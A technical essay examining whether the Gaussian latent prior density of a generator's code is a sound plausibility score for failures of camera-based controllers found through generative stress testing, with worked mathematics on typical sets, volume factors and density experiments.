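# Latent prior density as a plausibility score for controller failures found with image generators

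## Searching a generator's latent space for controller failures

An image generator turns a vector of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture. Engineers who test camera-based controllers, such as the software that steers a car or a taxiing aircraft from video, use generators in place of the camera and search for latent codes whose images make the controller fail. The search can find failures that would never occur on a road or runway, so the engineers want a score for how plausible each one is. Generators usually take their codes from a known probability distribution, the latent prior, which is most often a standard Gaussian. The prior's density at the failing code, called the latent density, is one possible score and takes almost no computation. Whether it is a good score depends on what "plausible" means and, less obviously, on how many numbers the code contains.

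### The controller in its loop

A camera-based controller works in a cycle. The vehicle is in some state, for instance a position and a heading. The camera produces an image from that state, the controller maps the image to an action such as a steering angle, and the action moves the vehicle into its next state, where the camera takes the next image. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, write the whole cycle as one equation:

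sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, C(P(sₜ)))

Here sₜ is the state at step t, P the camera, C the controller and f the dynamics of the vehicle. This is a closed loop, meaning that each action affects later images, so small errors can build up. *ZYT-World* (2026), which describes a driving simulator built on a video generator, argues that tests on fixed recordings cannot capture errors that compound through interaction.

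The running example comes from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020), which simulates a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing that takes one image per second. The state consists of the crosstrack position, which is the sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error. A small neural network estimates both from the image, and a linear rule turns the estimates into a rudder command. The controller fails if the aircraft strays more than 10 metres from the centreline. Under ordinary conditions, the aircraft was within about a metre of the centreline after 20 seconds in all 400 random simulations.

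Trying images directly is a poor way to find failures because there are too many possible images. The taxiing controller takes 8 by 16 grey images, or 128 pixel values. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2¹²⁸ possible images for a single frame, roughly 3 × 10³⁸, and almost all would look like static. Making small random changes to real images can also miss failures. Julian and colleagues tried 5,000 random disturbances at every step, changing each pixel by at most 3.5 percent of the brightness range, and kept whichever moved the network's output most. The aircraft never got more than 5 metres from the centreline. When they replaced the random draws with Marabou, a verification tool that can find close to the worst disturbance within given limits, the aircraft left the taxiway with the same 3.5 percent limit.

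A second problem, which better optimisation does not solve, is that pixel noise leaves out skid marks, changes of light and most other things that vary on a runway. Searching over these variations in pixel space would require a definition of every image that looks like a runway, as Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, and nobody knows how to write one.

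### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues trained a network to learn the definition from examples. They collected 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of the runway, at crosstrack positions up to 11 metres on either side and heading errors up to 30 degrees. They then trained a conditional generator, g(s, z), on these images. Its inputs are the two state variables s and a latent code z of two numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a system with four inputs instead of 128.

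The code z is meant to account for visual differences that the state doesn't determine. For example, the state omits how far along the runway the aircraft is, so it doesn't determine whether a centreline dash is in view. This matters because Julian and colleagues had found that the controller was easiest to fool when the aircraft crossed the centreline in the gap between two dashes.

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which the true image depends on the state and on an unobserved environment, such as lighting and perspective, whose distribution is unknown. The generator replaces that environment with a random vector from a uniform or Gaussian distribution that the designer picks. How well this substitute matches a real camera is a separate and significant problem.

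Geng and colleagues object to using a latent code. They argue that its entries have no physical meaning, so a safety proof must allow a wide range of values for them and therefore cover far more images than the real camera would produce. Their own model generates the image from the state alone. This is a reasonable trade-off for proofs, but it leaves a tester looking for failures caused by appearance with no latent space to search, because the model produces only one image per state.

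Several kinds of generator can fill the role, and for present purposes they differ mainly in how they get from code to image.

Katz and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator produces images from random codes, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real images. Only the generator is needed after training. The codes are usually much shorter than the images. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) explain in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* that finding the code for a given real image requires an additional method.

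A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. Training also pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian, so the decoder can generate new images from codes sampled from that Gaussian.

A normalizing flow is a network designed to be invertible. Every image corresponds to exactly one code, which has as many numbers as the image.

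A diffusion model starts from an array of Gaussian noise and removes the noise in steps until an image or a video remains. If the procedure adds no new randomness, the initial noise determines the result and is, in effect, the latent code. This code can be very large. For example, *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) optimised initial noise arrays of 921,600 numbers for a driving video model and 57,600 for a robot-arm model.

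Seo and colleagues looked for bad outcomes of action sequences fixed in advance. Other current systems run the controller during the simulation. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), the driving policy receives images from several cameras and produces an action or a planned path, the simulator moves the car, and a video model generates the next images.

### Adaptive stress testing

A generator gives the search something manageable to vary, but the search still needs a goal, and "find any failure" is a poor one. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that collision, so finding it teaches the designer very little. They note that in many domains failures can almost always be reached if the environment is hostile enough, so they look for the most likely path to failure.

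Their method needs a probability model for the disturbances, meaning anything random that the environment does to the system, such as wind or the behaviour of other vehicles. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t, the target is the sequence that maximises the product of the densities p(xₜ | sₜ), on condition that the last state is a failure. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that improves its choices by trial and reward, picks the disturbances. In the version that Julian and colleagues used for images, the reward has three cases:

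- At a failure, the reward is 0.
- At any step before the run ends, it is log p(a), where a is the disturbance at that step.
- If the run ends without a failure, it is −α − β × (distance from failure), with α and β very large.

The reward uses a logarithm because the agent maximises a sum, and a sum of log densities is the log of their product. The large penalty makes reaching a failure the agent's first priority and making that failure as likely as possible its second. A tester can also subtract a weighted probability term from the cost of every run, whether or not it fails. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes this form as sometimes easier to optimise.

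To apply this to images, Julian and colleagues reduced the agent's choice at each step to one number, δ, the largest change allowed to any pixel. Marabou then found the disturbance within that limit that pushed the controller's output furthest in the chosen direction. They calculated p(a) by evaluating a normal density centred on zero at δ, so small disturbances count as more likely than large ones.

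The search found a failure that would be hard to guess. At a limit of 3.5 percent, pushing the output as far as possible in the same direction at every step was not enough to drive the aircraft off the taxiway. The agent instead turned it right and then sharply left, crossing the centreline between two dashes. In replays of the same policy from other starting points along the runway, only the runs that crossed between dashes reached the edge.

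One failure took 11 steps with pixel changes of 4 percent and had a reported log-likelihood of −98.1. Another took 46 steps with changes averaging 2.8 percent and had −249.5. The longer failure was milder per step, at about −5.4 against −8.9, but it scored worse because the log-likelihood is summed over all steps. The normal density was also an assumption about pixel noise, since nobody had measured how often a wing camera produces such disturbances.

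### From pixel disturbances to latent codes

The same reward carries over to a generator almost unchanged. The agent now chooses a latent code zₜ at each frame in place of a pixel disturbance, and the latent prior supplies the density. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions that density is (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2), where ‖z‖ is the distance of the code from the origin, so the score for one code is

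log p(z) = −‖z‖²/2 − (d/2) log 2π

Only the distance matters. With d = 2, a code at the origin scores −1.84, the code (1, 1) scores −2.84, and any code at distance 3 scores −6.34, which makes its density about 90 times lower than at the origin. If the tester redraws the code at every one of T frames, the scores add:

log p(z₁, …, z_T) = −½ (‖z₁‖² + … + ‖z_T‖²) − (Td/2) log 2π

The constant at the end cancels when two failures have the same number of frames. Otherwise, each additional frame subtracts at least 0.92 per dimension from the log density, which favors shorter failures, as in the taxiing experiment.

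Redrawing the code for each frame also assumes that frames are independent, but weather and light persist from one frame to the next. Ten frames of the same glare would count as ten separate coincidences. The glare counts once if the tester keeps one code for the whole run or uses a video model with one noise array for a whole clip. The same visible failure can therefore get very different scores depending on how the tester set up the codes.

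Published methods use similar measures, but not this exact score. Buzhinsky and colleagues tested image classifiers by searching for the worst change to a latent code within a bound on its likelihood as Gaussian noise, which is equivalent to a bound on its length. Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, searched the latent space of a VAE decoder for scenes that raise a robot's control cost, and penalised the squared distance from the original scene's code. That penalty is, up to a constant and a scale factor, a Gaussian log density centred on the original scene's code instead of on the origin.

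The search needs some constraint of this sort. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) points out that repeatedly adding Gaussian noise to a code spreads the codes more and more widely, while the model assumes they come from a standard Gaussian. Rewarding high density is one possible constraint. Seo and colleagues instead pull the noise towards a distance of √d from the origin, because nearly all high-dimensional Gaussian samples lie near that distance.

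### Three questions in the word "plausible"

Agarwal and Chinchali want their scenes to be "realistic enough to plausibly encounter during real-world testing". This combines two requirements, that a scene be realistic and that it could plausibly come up in testing. Adaptive stress testing adds a third.

One demand is that the image be realistic enough to pass for a picture from the real camera. The taxiing generator gives a reason to doubt that density measures this. Its latent prior is uniform, so every permitted code has the same density. (Geng and colleagues describe the code as Gaussian, but Katz and colleagues drew it uniformly.) Even so, codes near the edge of the range often produced images with visible artifacts, and Katz and colleagues cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8 to remove them. Density can also fail to track image quality when the codes are Gaussian. *Discovering Failure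 Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) reports distorted images from codes that pass statistical tests as ordinary Gaussian samples, and finds whole connected regions of such codes.

Operational probability is how often the deployed system would meet a condition. An image can look entirely real and still show a rare condition, such as low sun shining straight into the lens, which may last a few minutes a day. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), a disturbance model for safety testing should reflect how likely disturbances are in real operation, and its designers typically base it on real-world data or expert knowledge. Designers choose a Gaussian latent prior for convenience, however, and the training images determine what the codes represent. When Seo and colleagues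 tried to steer a driving model towards collisions, the version trained without collision data could not produce them, even though collisions happen in real driving. They call an outcome plausible when the trained model supports it, and they warn that such an outcome may not be physically plausible.

The remaining question is whether this failure is more likely than the other failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding the most likely failure as a separate task, called most-likely failure analysis. It distinguishes this from falsification, where any failure will do, and from estimating the total probability of failure. The latent density seems best suited to ranking failures, because a ranking needs no absolute frequencies and the stress-testing reward maximises this density. However, the most likely failure in a list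 can still be very rare in service, and its image can look wrong. The discussion below therefore tests the latent density separately against realism, operational probability and the ranking of failures.

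## What the Gaussian density of a latent code measures

The Gaussian score depends only on a code's distance from the origin, so using it to judge plausibility assumes that images get stranger as codes get farther from the origin. This assumption has two problems. First, in high dimensions, a random code almost never lands near the origin, where the density is highest. Second, the density of a code differs from the density of the image that the generator makes from it, so two codes with very different scores can give equally common images.

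### Where random codes fall

A density is a probability per unit of volume. The probability that a random code falls in a small region is roughly the density there times the region's volume, so a tiny region can have a very high density and almost no probability. This is true of the region near the origin when the code contains many numbers.

When d = 100, moving from distance 10 to distance 5 multiplies the density by e^37.5, or about 2 × 10¹⁶. But a ball of radius 5 has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times less volume than a ball of radius 10. The loss of volume far outweighs the gain in density, so fewer than one random code in 10 trillion falls within distance 5 of the origin. When d = 2, halving the radius reduces the volume only by a factor of four, and 22 percent of codes fall within half the typical distance.

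A short calculation gives the typical distance. The squared distance of a code from the origin is

‖z‖² = z₁² + … + z_d²

The terms are independent, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so their sum follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d. When d is large, the standard deviation, √(2d), is small compared with d, so almost every code has a squared distance near d and a distance near √d.

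The spread of the distance hardly depends on d. Near √d, a change of s in the squared distance changes the distance by about s/(2√d). Setting s to √(2d), the standard deviation of the squared distance, gives √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2, or about 0.71. Seo and colleagues prove that the standard deviation of the distance tends to this value as d grows, and it is already 0.66 at d = 2. So as d rises, the codes form a shell whose radius grows while its thickness stays nearly constant.

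The exact distribution of the distance r is the chi distribution, which Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, use to describe the noise fed to diffusion models:

f(r) = r^(d−1) e^(−r²/2) / (2^(d/2−1) Γ(d/2))

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. In the numerator, r^(d−1) grows in proportion to the surface area of a sphere of radius r, while the Gaussian density shrinks as r increases. Their product peaks at r = √(d−1). For Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose initial noise has 16,384 numbers, the typical distance is 128, and about 99.5 percent of random noise arrays lie at distances between 126 and 130.

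### The typical set

Information theory has a name for the region that holds nearly all the probability. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, Seo and colleagues write the typical set as

T_δ = { z : | −(1/d) log p(z) − ½ log(2πe) | ≤ δ }

Here δ is a small tolerance. The term ½ log(2πe), about 1.42, is the entropy of a single standard Gaussian variable, or its average negative log density. The typical set therefore contains the codes whose log density per dimension is close to average. Substituting the Gaussian density reduces the condition to | ‖z‖²/d − 1 | ≤ 2δ, which describes a shell around distance √d. The origin has the highest density of any code, but it is outside this shell for any δ below ½.

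*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) reproduces the textbook definition of the typical set, which concerns a long sequence of independent samples. The definition applies to a single code because the d numbers in the code are themselves independent samples. The typical set is therefore only useful when d is large. With δ = 0.05, the shell holds 7 percent of random codes at d = 2, about half at d = 100 and practically all of them at d = 16,384.

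A code can lie at a typical distance from the origin and still be atypical in other ways. Consider a code of 921,600 numbers in which the first is 960 and all the others are zero. Its distance from the origin is exactly √d, which puts it in the middle of the shell. The latent density depends only on distance, so this code has the same density as an average sample. But the largest number in a random code of that length is usually about 5, so nobody will ever draw this one. Seo and colleagues make the general point that distance is only one of many statistics of Gaussian noise.

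### How large the error is

The origin scores higher than any other code z by ‖z‖²/2, which averages d/2. This difference is in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and each nat is a factor of about 2.72 in density.

| Latent code | d | Typical distance from the origin | Lead of the origin over an average code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | 2 | 1.4 | 1 nat |
| A hundred numbers | 100 | 10 | 50 nats |
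| Stable Diffusion noise | 16,384 | 128 | 8,192 nats |
| Robot-arm video model | 57,600 | 240 | 28,800 nats |
| Driving video model | 921,600 | 960 | 460,800 nats |

A 50-nat lead in log density is a density ratio of about 5 × 10²¹. For the driving model, the ratio has about 200,000 digits. If these ratios measured plausibility, the all-zero code would be overwhelmingly more plausible than anything the generator has produced.

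Ordinary codes also differ widely in density. If a tester draws two codes at random, the difference between their log densities has a standard deviation of √d nats, because each log density is a constant minus half the code's squared distance from the origin, and that squared distance has variance 2d. At d = 100 the standard deviation is 10 nats, so one code can easily have a density 20,000 times that of the other. For the driving model it is 960 nats. Both codes come from the same prior, so their ranking by density mostly reflects chance.

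In two dimensions, a code's relative density (its density divided by the density at the origin) equals the fraction of random codes that lie further out. Both are e^(−r²/2) for a code at distance r from the origin. A relative density of 1 percent therefore means that only 1 percent of random codes are more extreme, which is probably what most people have in mind when they call a code unlikely. This match is exact only in two dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a code at distance 10 has a relative density of 2 × 10⁻²², yet about half of all random codes lie further out.

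A tester with a small code can still leave the safe case if the search redraws the code at every frame. With a two-number Gaussian code, a run of 100 frames has 200 latent dimensions. Such a run takes less than two minutes of simulated time at the taxiing aircraft's one image per second. An ordinary run of this length scores about 100 nats below a run in which every code is zero, with a standard deviation of 10 nats between runs.

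A very unusual frame can also have little effect on the total. Suppose 99 of the codes are ordinary and one lies at distance 5, which happens about once in 270,000 draws. That frame's log density is 12.5 nats below the maximum, compared with 1 nat for an average frame, so the total falls by little more than one standard deviation. If the other 99 codes are all zero instead, the run still contains the unusual frame but scores 87.5 nats higher than an average run. A search that maximises log density therefore tends to favour runs like this, in which most frames come from codes that random sampling would hardly ever produce together.

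### Zero noise and the zero code

Adaptive stress testing took its density score from a setting where the score made more sense. In the taxiing experiment of Julian and colleagues, the score applied to a disturbance of the camera image. A disturbance of zero left the image unchanged, and a larger value changed it more. A single number described the disturbance in each frame, so each frame added only one dimension.

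Sensor noise also concentrates in a shell. If each of the 128 pixels carried independent Gaussian noise, a noise-free frame would be as improbable as the zero code of a generator with 128 latent numbers. But this would matter little, because the noise-free frame is still a good picture of the runway, and the size of the noise still measures how much the picture has changed.

A generator has no undisturbed image to measure from. In the taxiing generator of Katz and colleagues, a view with a centreline dash is no more disturbed than a view without one, so there is no reason to place either at the origin of the latent space. Training doesn't assign a particular image to the origin either, because the loss that Katz and colleagues minimise is an average over random codes and states, with no term that fixes which image appears there. In a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, training never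 samples the region near the origin, and the images there are often blurry.

### From the density of a code to the density of an image

Suppose the code does sit at an ordinary distance. Its density may still say little about how common the image is, because the generator stretches some parts of the latent space and compresses others. For an invertible generator x = g(z), the change-of-variables formula gives the image density:

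p_X(x) = p(z) / |det J(z)|

J(z), the Jacobian, is the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent number. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which g enlarges a small volume around z. Where the generator spreads codes apart, the image density falls, and where it packs them together, the image density rises. In logarithms,

log p_X(x) = log p(z) − log |det J(z)|

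and the latent score consists of the first term alone. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, use the formula in failure testing, where their flows model the outcomes of simulated robots, a racing car and an F-16 instead of images.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the second term can matter. Let x be the position of the taxiing aircraft within one cycle of the centreline markings, running from 0 at the start of a dash to 1 at the start of the next. At a steady speed the aircraft spends equal time at every position, so x is uniform. A generator with one Gaussian latent number reproduces this exactly if x = Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. The derivative of Φ is the Gaussian density φ, so

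p_X(x) = φ(z) / φ(z) = 1

for every x. The latent score, however, varies. The position x = 0.5 has the code 0, where the density is 0.399. The position x = 0.99 has the code 2.33, where it is 0.027. The score thus rates the first position about 15 times as plausible as the second, although the camera sees both equally often. If the engineer had started counting the cycle in the gap instead of at the dash, the second view would have had a code near zero and almost the highest possible score.

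Most GANs and VAEs have fewer latent numbers than pixels, and their Jacobian isn't square. With the aircraft's state held fixed, the taxiing generator has a Jacobian of 128 rows and 2 columns, which has no determinant. *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* (2020) gives the version for this case:

p_X(x) = p(z) / √det(J(z)ᵀJ(z))

The denominator is again a volume factor. For example, a generator that turns one latent number into two pixels by x = (3z, 4z) has JᵀJ = 3² + 4² = 25. Its volume factor is √25 = 5, since a step of length 1 in the latent space becomes a step of length 5 in the image. If two codes produce the same image, that image's density is the sum of their contributions.

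When the latent code has fewer numbers than the image has pixels, the generated images form a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and this formula gives density per unit of area on that surface. It assigns no density to images off the surface, however realistic, and most real photographs will be off it. Katz and colleagues considered it unlikely that their generator would reproduce a training image exactly, and instead measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one.

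Their generator also shows that the density of images can vary even when the latent density is uniform. The simplified version they used for verification is a piecewise linear network, which divides the latent space into regions. Within each region, the image is g(z) = Az + b for a fixed matrix A and vector b, so the volume factor is constant there but can change from one region to the next. *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* proves that a uniform latent prior gives a uniform spread of images over the surface only if the volume factor is the same in every region. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, so some taxiing images probably have higher density than others even though all codes score the same.

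The missing term can require a lot of computation. A 128-by-2 Jacobian is easy to compute, but the driving video model turns 921,600 noise numbers into an equally large compressed video, which a decoder then expands into frames. The Jacobian of the first step alone would have about 850 billion entries.

### The same images under different codes

The choice of where to start the dash cycle is one example of a more general freedom in how codes are assigned to images. Let r be an invertible map of the latent space that leaves the Gaussian unchanged, so that if z is a standard Gaussian vector, r(z) is one too. Define a second generator by g′(z) = g(r⁻¹(z)). It produces the same images as g with the same frequencies, but an image with code z under g has code r(z) under g′. If r(z) lies at a different distance from the origin than z, the image gets a different score.

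Rotations preserve both the Gaussian and each code's distance from the origin, so they don't change how the images rank by density. Other maps preserve the Gaussian but change the ranking. In two dimensions, let u = e^(−‖z‖²/2), the density of a code z relative to the density at the origin. For random codes, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and so is 1 − u. Suppose each code keeps its direction but moves to the distance at which its relative density is 1 − u. A code at distance 0.5 moves to about 2.07, and a code at 2.07 moves to about 0.5. The codes still have the same Gaussian distribution, but the ranking of the images is completely reversed.

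That map tears the plane apart at the origin, and one might hope that continuous maps are safe. Le Lan and Dinh prove otherwise. For any two points in a latent space of at least two dimensions, they construct a continuous invertible map that preserves the whole distribution and exchanges the densities of the two points. The construction has three steps:

- Stretch the space so that the distribution becomes uniform on a cube. For a Gaussian, applying Φ to each number does this.
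- Swap the two points by rotating a small area around their midpoint. The rotation is a half turn at the distance of the two points and fades to nothing at the edge of the area. It preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform. If no suitable ball fits inside the cube, a linear map makes room first.
- Undo the first step, which brings back the Gaussian.

Training gives no reason to prefer g over g′, because the GAN loss depends only on the distribution of generated images, which is identical for both. Two engineers could therefore train equally good generators on the same data and get opposite rankings of the same two failures.

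The codes of a real generator might still be arranged in some meaningful order, because networks don't learn arbitrary functions and a relabelled generator may need sharp bends that training tends to avoid. Le Lan and Dinh's theorem doesn't exclude this, but it does mean that neither a Gaussian prior nor a perfect fit to the data can guarantee it. A tester who relies on the order therefore needs to check it for the generator they are using.

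Relabelling the latent space can change the latent density but not the image density, because the volume factor compensates. The image density does, however, depend on how the engineer encodes the image. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) constructs a change of variables that leaves ordinary data with no low-density region, so a search for anomalies at low density finds nothing. In another example, Le Lan and Dinh generate 15,625 pixels, nearly all in shades of black, with a few white ones that any viewer would pick out as odd. The white pixels have about the same density as the black ones, because their colours fill a volume a thousand times smaller. A density threshold instead flags one particular shade of dark grey.

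Neither kind of relabelling changes the probability of a set of images. For example, the probability that a random code gives an image in which the controller fails is the same for g and g′ and for any encoding of the pixels. Le Lan and Dinh note that methods based on such probabilities still require someone to choose the sets, which at least makes the choice explicit.

### Images between clusters

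Real images sometimes fall into separate groups with nothing realistic in between. For example, a picture can show a red or a green traffic light, but a blend of two such pictures does not show a real traffic light. If a generator covers both groups and is continuous, meaning that small changes in the code make small changes in the image, it must also produce images in between.

*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) illustrates this with one latent number, uniform between −1 and 1, and real data that take only the values −2 and 2, each half the time. The ideal generator outputs −2 for negative codes and 2 for positive ones, with a jump at zero. A continuous generator has to pass through every value in between, so it can only approximate the jump with a steep climb. Making the climb steeper conflicts with the methods that keep training stable.

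Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, work out how much this costs with a Gaussian prior. Suppose the data form two equally common groups separated by a distance D, and moving a code by one unit changes the image by at most L. Then a path through the latent space from one group to the other needs a length of at least D/L to cross the gap. All the codes along that stretch give in-between images. If a generator produces both groups equally often, the share α of its images that belong to the real data satisfies

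α + (D / (√(2π) L)) × exp(−[Φ⁻¹(α/2)]² / 2) ≤ 1

For D/L = 0.1, this makes α at most about 0.96, so at least 4 percent of random codes give images that belong to neither group. A steeper generator, with a larger L, reduces this share but can't bring it to zero. The share rises with more groups. In a two-dimensional experiment with 25 widely separated groups, the share of good samples fell close to zero.

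These in-between codes lie about as far from the origin as other codes do. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, by which the smallest boundary between two equally probable halves of the latent space is a flat plane through the origin. The in-between codes then form a thin slab around that plane. At d = 100, the slab keeps one coordinate near zero and leaves the other 99 free, so the average squared distance from the origin is about 99 instead of 100, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of 14. The latent score would rate these codes about half a nat better than the rest on average, and the origin, which has the highest score, lies in the middle of the slab. A trained generator won't necessarily find this ideal boundary, and Tanielian and colleagues know of no way to enforce it. But in their two-group example, the trained network did split the Gaussian latent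 space along a band of this kind.

By contrast, the volume factor tends to be large inside the band, because the generator has to cross the gap D within a narrow strip of codes and the image changes fast there. Tanielian and colleagues used this rapid change to filter out bad images. They added small random noise to each code about ten times, measured how much the image changed, and discarded the codes with the largest changes. This estimates the sum of the squared stretching factors of the Jacobian, whereas the volume factor is the product of the factors themselves, but both tend to be large where the generator crosses a gap. On a mixture of nine groups, keeping the 70 percent of samples with the smallest changes left almost only good ones. On handwritten digits, discarding a fifth of the images raised precision, the share of images that resemble real data, from 91.2 to 93.3 percent. Recall,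 the share of real data that the generator covers, fell from 93.7 to 91.8 percent. The images with the largest changes included digits halfway between a 0 and a 6.

They also used BigGAN, a large image generator for everyday objects, to compare the filter with truncation, which pulls codes towards the origin. The filter did better on varied classes such as bubbles, while truncation worked particularly well for simpler ones such as parachutes. This fits the geometry, since pulling codes towards the origin can't remove a band that runs through it.

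Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk tested the volume factor more directly in *Polarity Sampling* (2022). They drew about 200,000 codes for each of several trained generators, approximated the volume factor at each code by multiplying its largest stretching factors, and resampled the codes in proportion to that product raised to a power ρ. A negative ρ favours codes with small volume factors, which mean a high image density when the latent prior is uniform, and it gave images of high visual quality. A positive ρ gave more varied images, some of which no longer looked like the training data.

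The term that the latent score omits therefore carries information about image quality, but it measures other things too. The densest BigGAN images tended to lose their backgrounds, and the densest animal faces were younger and smoother. The densest images from a generator of coloured digits were mostly ones, the digit whose shape varies least. An image with a large volume factor may be a failed blend of two groups or a member of a varied group, and a controller tester wants to keep the second kind. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) adds that a related method, which uses the volume factor to sample evenly over a generator's images, assumes that the generator has already learned the surface of real images well.

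Newer generators still have the topological problem. The output of a diffusion model without added randomness is a continuous function of its initial noise, so the same argument applies, and Kruse and colleagues mention the same mismatch for normalizing flows. *Manifold-Aligned Generative Transport* (2026) still compares diffusion models, flow-based models and GANs by the share of samples that land more than 0.1 from a known surface. The effect on a controller test depends on the scene. Tanielian and colleagues point out that giving the generator a class label reduces the number of groups it has to cover at once, and the aircraft's state does something similar in the taxiing generator. Its views also change smoothly as the dashes slide through the frame, so there may be few gaps to cross. A generator for city driving has more distinct cases to cover, such as red and green lights, wet and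 dry roads, and the presence or absence of cars.

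## How images change with distance from the origin

A trained generator might arrange its images in a meaningful order around the origin, although the mathematics does not require it to. Researchers look for evidence of this either by changing the length of a latent code and examining the resulting picture, or by measuring the density of the image itself. Flows and diffusion models tend to give blurred or empty pictures when the code is too short, while GANs often give better pictures when the code moves towards the average.

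### Changing the length of the code

Chávez (2021), in *Generative Flows as a General Purpose Solution for Inverse Problems*, trained a normalizing flow on photographs of faces reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and drew codes from Gaussians with different standard deviations σ. Each code has 3,072 numbers, so almost all codes drawn with a given σ lie about 55σ from the origin. At σ = 0, every code is the zero code, which produced a blurry, unrealistic face. Larger values of σ added visual artifacts. The most realistic faces came from values between 0.8 and 1.2, apparently judged by eye from 16 samples per setting.

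That range, from 44 to 67, is much wider than the shell in which random codes fall, since 99 percent of them lie within 2 of the typical distance. The log density drops by about 1,230 nats from the near end of the range to the far end. The latent score can therefore change greatly while the faces stay about equally realistic, and a code far outside the typical set can still give a good picture.

Several methods for repairing damaged photographs search for a code whose image matches the damaged picture. They also penalize the code's squared length, on the assumption that a high latent density keeps the image realistic. A tester who scores failures by latent density makes the same assumption. Chávez tried many weights for this penalty to find the best one for each repair task. For a method that starts its search at the zero code, the best weight was zero in three of the four tasks. A method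 that starts from a random code did best with a small penalty.

Chávez then replaced the latent density in the penalty with the image density. In deblurring, the new method raised average accuracy to 39.7 decibels, from 37.2 for the better of the two older results. Results for filling in missing regions and adding colour hardly changed. The new method also measured the mismatch with the damaged picture differently, so the change of density may not account for the whole gain. In noise removal, the method also erased some background detail, which later work on image density helps to explain.

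Samuel and colleagues took one noise array in Stable Diffusion, kept its direction, and varied its length around the typical value of 128. The images got worse as the array became either longer or shorter than this. Two automatic measures also showed the decline: the share of images that a pretrained classifier assigned to the intended class, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for a better match. The researchers attribute the decline to the model being trained only on lengths close to 128.

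A code of typical length can still produce a bad picture. In another experiment, they took between 3 and 25 photographs of the same kind of object, recovered the noise array, or code, behind each one, and averaged the codes. Independent numbers partly cancel when averaged, so the average of 25 independent codes would have a length of about 26 instead of 128. The classifier recognised none of the images made from these averages, and only 28 percent when each average was stretched back to the typical length. It recognised 67 percent with a more elaborate average, which also keeps the paths between the codes at likely distances from the origin.

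The 28 percent is surprisingly low. If the recovered arrays were independent Gaussian samples, their rescaled average would also be a Gaussian sample and should produce images as good as any other's. The arrays probably share some structure that averaging strengthens and that can't be detected from their length.

### Images with the highest density

The image density includes the volume factor that the latent score leaves out, so it might be the better measure of realism. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) tested this in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* by using a diffusion model to generate images of unusually high density.

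The usual random sampler of a diffusion model removes noise in steps and adds a little fresh noise at each step. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg ran it normally down to a chosen noise level, then stopped adding fresh noise. This steers the result towards the most probable clean image given the partly denoised one. It finds that image exactly only when the data are Gaussian, but it worked well enough in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, they compared each result with 512 ordinary samples generated from the same partly denoised image. At every noise level they tried, none of these samples had a higher density than the result.

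On models of faces, churches and everyday objects, the high-density images looked wrong in ways that depended on when the fresh noise stopped:

- Stopping it early, while the image was still mostly noise, gave nearly blank pictures.
- Stopping it at a moderate noise level gave cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons.
- Stopping it late gave blurry photographs.

A second test measured the density of 192 photographs of faces and of six versions of each, blurred at different strengths. Blurring always raised the density, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across all 1,344 pictures, the log density had a correlation of 0.97 with how little information the picture contained, measured by its file size after PNG compression. The correlation is probably higher than it would be for ordinary photographs, because 1,152 of the pictures were blurred and blur affects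 both quantities.

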